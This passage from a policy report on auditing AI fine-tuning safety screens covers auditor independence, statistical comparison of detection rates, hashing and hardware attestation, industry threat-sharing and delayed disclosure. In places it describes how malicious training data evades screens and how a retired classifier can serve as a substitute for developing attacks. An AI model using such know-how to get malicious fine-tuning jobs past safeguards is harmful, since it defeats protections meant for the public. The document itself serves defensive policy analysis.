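The main objection to private audits is that the audited company chooses the auditor and usually pays for the audit. The Illinois and California laws both allow this. In Illinois, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Under California's law, reasonable pay isn't a conflict of interest by itself, but auditors may not review their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit.

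These rules don't remove auditors' incentive to be lenient. An Illinois developer must hire an auditor every year, so an auditor who fails a company in 2028 may lose the contract for 2029 even though the 2028 fee was fixed. Auditors can also attract customers by gaining a reputation for asking fewer questions.

Concern for their reputation should push auditors the other way, since nobody values a certificate from a firm that passes everyone. But this works only if their mistakes are eventually discovered. If an accountant approves false accounts, the company may go bankrupt, and investors will ask why nobody noticed. An auditor's approval of a poor fine-tuning screen may be harder to discover, because the malicious jobs that get through may never be noticed.

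In an experiment reported in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the incentives of pollution auditors at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and their plants then polluted less.

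The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. It also concerned smoke and dust, which are easier to measure than how well a screen works. But a second auditor could repeat a sample of screening tests in the same way. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running its law, so lawmakers could add audit fees to that charge and let the state assign the auditors.

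Random assignment would be harder for embedded evaluators because few organisations have the necessary skills. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it, which addresses part of the problem. But evaluators who want to be invited back still depend on the company's goodwill, even if the company doesn't pay them. Reuters reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in negotiations.

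### A public result that reveals no criteria

Suppose an auditor prepares 400 malicious training datasets, keeps them otherwise secret and submits them all to each of two fine-tuning services. The first catches 300 and the second catches 340, so their detection rates are 75% and 85%. The auditor can publish those figures without knowing either service's definitions or thresholds.

The difference of 10 percentage points is partly a matter of which datasets the auditor happened to prepare. The usual allowance for chance is:

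margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 400 + 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 400) ≈ 5.5 percentage points

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5 to 15.5 points. The second service is very probably better at catching the kinds of attacks tested, but its lead could be small or large.

The formula treats the two sets of results as unrelated, although both services saw the same files. If the second service caught everything the first did and 40 more files, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 13 points. If no file got past both services, it would widen slightly, to about 4 to 16. An auditor should therefore also publish how many files got past both services. Publishing that count still wouldn't reveal the screening criteria.

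The result doesn't cover methods of attack that weren't in the test. For example, 20% of real attacks might use a method that the auditor left out, and the first service might catch all of those attacks while the second catches none. If the test results hold for the other 80%, the first service would catch 80% of real attacks (0.8 × 75% + 20%) and the second only 68% (0.8 × 85%), even though the second did better in the audit.

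The auditor would also need to submit legitimate datasets, because a service that refused every file would catch all 400 attacks. The published report could list the general types of attack used, but more detail would help a provider prepare for the next test.

The test also becomes less useful each time the auditor runs it, because the provider receives a copy of every file. A provider could add the 400 datasets to its classifier's training data and catch nearly all of them the following year, without getting better at catching new ones. The auditor would have to prepare new datasets for each audit, or run the test on a sealed copy of the screen and remove the files afterwards.

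### Proving that the audited screen is the one in use

A provider could pass an audit with a strict screen and run a looser one for the rest of the year. An auditor can make this harder by submitting test files through ordinary customer accounts, but that shows only how the screen behaved on the days of the test. Cryptography and special hardware could provide more continuous evidence.

The simplest cryptographic tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one threshold in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash. After testing a screen, the auditor could compute and publish a single hash of its code, classifiers and thresholds.

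A hash of a threshold alone would be unsafe. If there are only 100 possible thresholds, a stranger can compute all 100 hashes and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

The published hash identifies the audited screen but doesn't prove that the provider is running it. The provider could prove this through hardware attestation, which uses a processor with a protected area for sensitive programs. When the screen loads there, the processor computes the screen's hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and compare the hash with the one the auditor published.

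The provider could still run the audited screen and ignore its verdicts, or let a favoured customer bypass it. To prevent this, the protected program would have to sign a receipt for every file it accepted, and the training system would have to reject any file without one. The training system would need attestation too, because otherwise the provider could remove the receipt check without being detected.

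A zero-knowledge proof could serve some of the same purposes without trusted hardware. The provider would first publish the classifier's hash, then supply a mathematical proof with each verdict that the classifier with that hash produced it. The proof would reveal nothing else about the classifier.

These tools differ a lot in maturity. Hashes take little compute, and programmers use them every day. Cloud companies already sell hardware attestation for ordinary processors and for some of the graphics processors that run AI models. Researchers have produced zero-knowledge proofs for language models, but a proof can take minutes for a calculation the model completes in seconds. Proofs would be easier to produce for a small classifier than for an AI agent that examines a whole job.

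None of the four companies compared earlier describes using attestation to let outsiders check its fine-tuning screen. Hardware attestation would be better at catching unannounced changes than at stopping a provider determined to cheat. Researchers with physical access to a machine have repeatedly extracted secrets from its protected processor, and a fine-tuning provider owns or rents the machines it uses.

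Each legitimate update would also change the hash. The provider could pay for another full audit, or the auditor could repeat a smaller test and approve the new version. Either way, the new hash would give researchers dated notice of the change, which they now lack.

### Sharing details with competitors

A method that evades one company's screen may well work on another's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives large AI companies a way to warn each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the six members agreed to tell each other about flaws in AI models and their safeguards, threats from attackers, and dangerous abilities in new models.

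A new way of getting malicious data past a screen would fit the agreement because it is a flaw in a safeguard, but a pass threshold or a definition of violence fits less clearly. Members keep their exchanges confidential, so the public can't tell whether any of them has raised fine-tuning.

A weakness that several companies share falls under what Swire calls "information sharing", because knowing about it would greatly help both attackers and defenders. By the same logic, companies have little reason to exchange thresholds, since a threshold of 0.3 is no use to a competitor whose classifier scores files differently. An example of a file that should have failed screening would still be useful to that competitor.

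The forum's membership leaves out smaller hosts. The six members that signed the agreement did not include Thinking Machines Lab or the many other companies that host open-weight models. An attacker who fails on Azure could move to a host that never received the warning. This gap matters less for open-weight models, because a well-equipped attacker can train them privately anyway, and forum members run most of the services that fine-tune closed models.

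Admitting every host would also make a leak more likely. If each company has a 2% chance of losing control of the information in a given year (the same invented figure as before), the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six members and 45% with 30. A compromise would be to send smaller hosts an improved classifier or a warning about the general type of attack, and keep the working examples among companies that can protect them.

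Cooperation between competitors also carries legal risks. Crowell & Moring warn that the accord's plan for companies to "meet regularly to establish standards" could raise antitrust concerns, and report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Companies that agreed on a common pass threshold could face a similar complaint, since they would be deciding together which customers to refuse. Sharing information about an attack seems safer, because each company still decides for itself how to respond.

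Sharing details within the industry can improve screens, but it doesn't help the games company whose file keeps failing. It also doesn't let the public compare services.

### Publishing after a delay

Computer security has a well-established practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which somebody who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. Hall and colleagues contrast this with full disclosure, in which the finder tells everyone at once, including attackers. The right delay before publication depends on the circumstances, but Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally allows 90 days.

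Hall and colleagues point out that hiding a flawed system doesn't remove the flaw, and that publication lets other developers learn from it. A deadline also pressures a developer who would prefer to do nothing. A fine-tuning provider could accept the same terms when a researcher reports a way past its screen, though it might need longer than 90 days to retrain a classifier without making it reject more legitimate files.

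A provider could likewise publish its own screening criteria after replacing them. This is riskier than disclosing a software bug after fixing it. A description of a fixed bug is of little use against updated machines, whereas old screening criteria remain useful to an attacker for as long as the new ones resemble them.

| Retired item | How useful it remains to an attacker | When a provider could publish it |
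|---|---|---|
| Overall error rates | Slightly | After time to repair serious faults |
| Test prompts | Slightly, as a hint about which subjects the provider tests | After replacing the whole set |
| Pass threshold | Slightly if the classifier is new, more if only the threshold has moved | When the classifier changes |
| Definitions | As useful as before, if the new ones are nearly the same | A delay makes little difference |
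| Classifier | Possibly very useful, if its successor learned from similar data | Only after testing how well old attacks work on the new one |

The classifier is the hardest case for delayed publication, because attackers could use a retired version to develop attacks on its replacement. FAR.AI's attack on chat filters succeeded a third of the time even though the researchers developed it mainly on a substitute, and a retired classifier might be a much closer substitute than theirs.

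A provider could measure this risk before publishing anything. It would ask one group of testers to prepare malicious files using only public information and another to prepare them with the retired classifier, then run all the files through the new screen. If 10% of the first group's files passed and 15% of the second group's did, the retired classifier would have added 5 percentage points to the success rate. By the formula given earlier for testers, the provider would need about 680 files per group to reliably detect a difference that large, assuming one file's result doesn't affect another's. The provider should set the largest increase it will accept before it sees the results.

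Delayed publication would help researchers more than customers. A customer whose file failed screening in 2026 gains little from reading the criteria in 2028, but a researcher could use them to explain old results, and a journalist could check what the provider said at the time. To prove that it had released the real criteria, the provider could publish a hash of the criteria while they were still in use. Anyone could later compare it with the hash of the released files.

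OpenAI could try this after its self-serve platform closes to new jobs. Before releasing the old criteria, it would need to ask Microsoft how closely they resemble the screen that still protects OpenAI's models on Azure.
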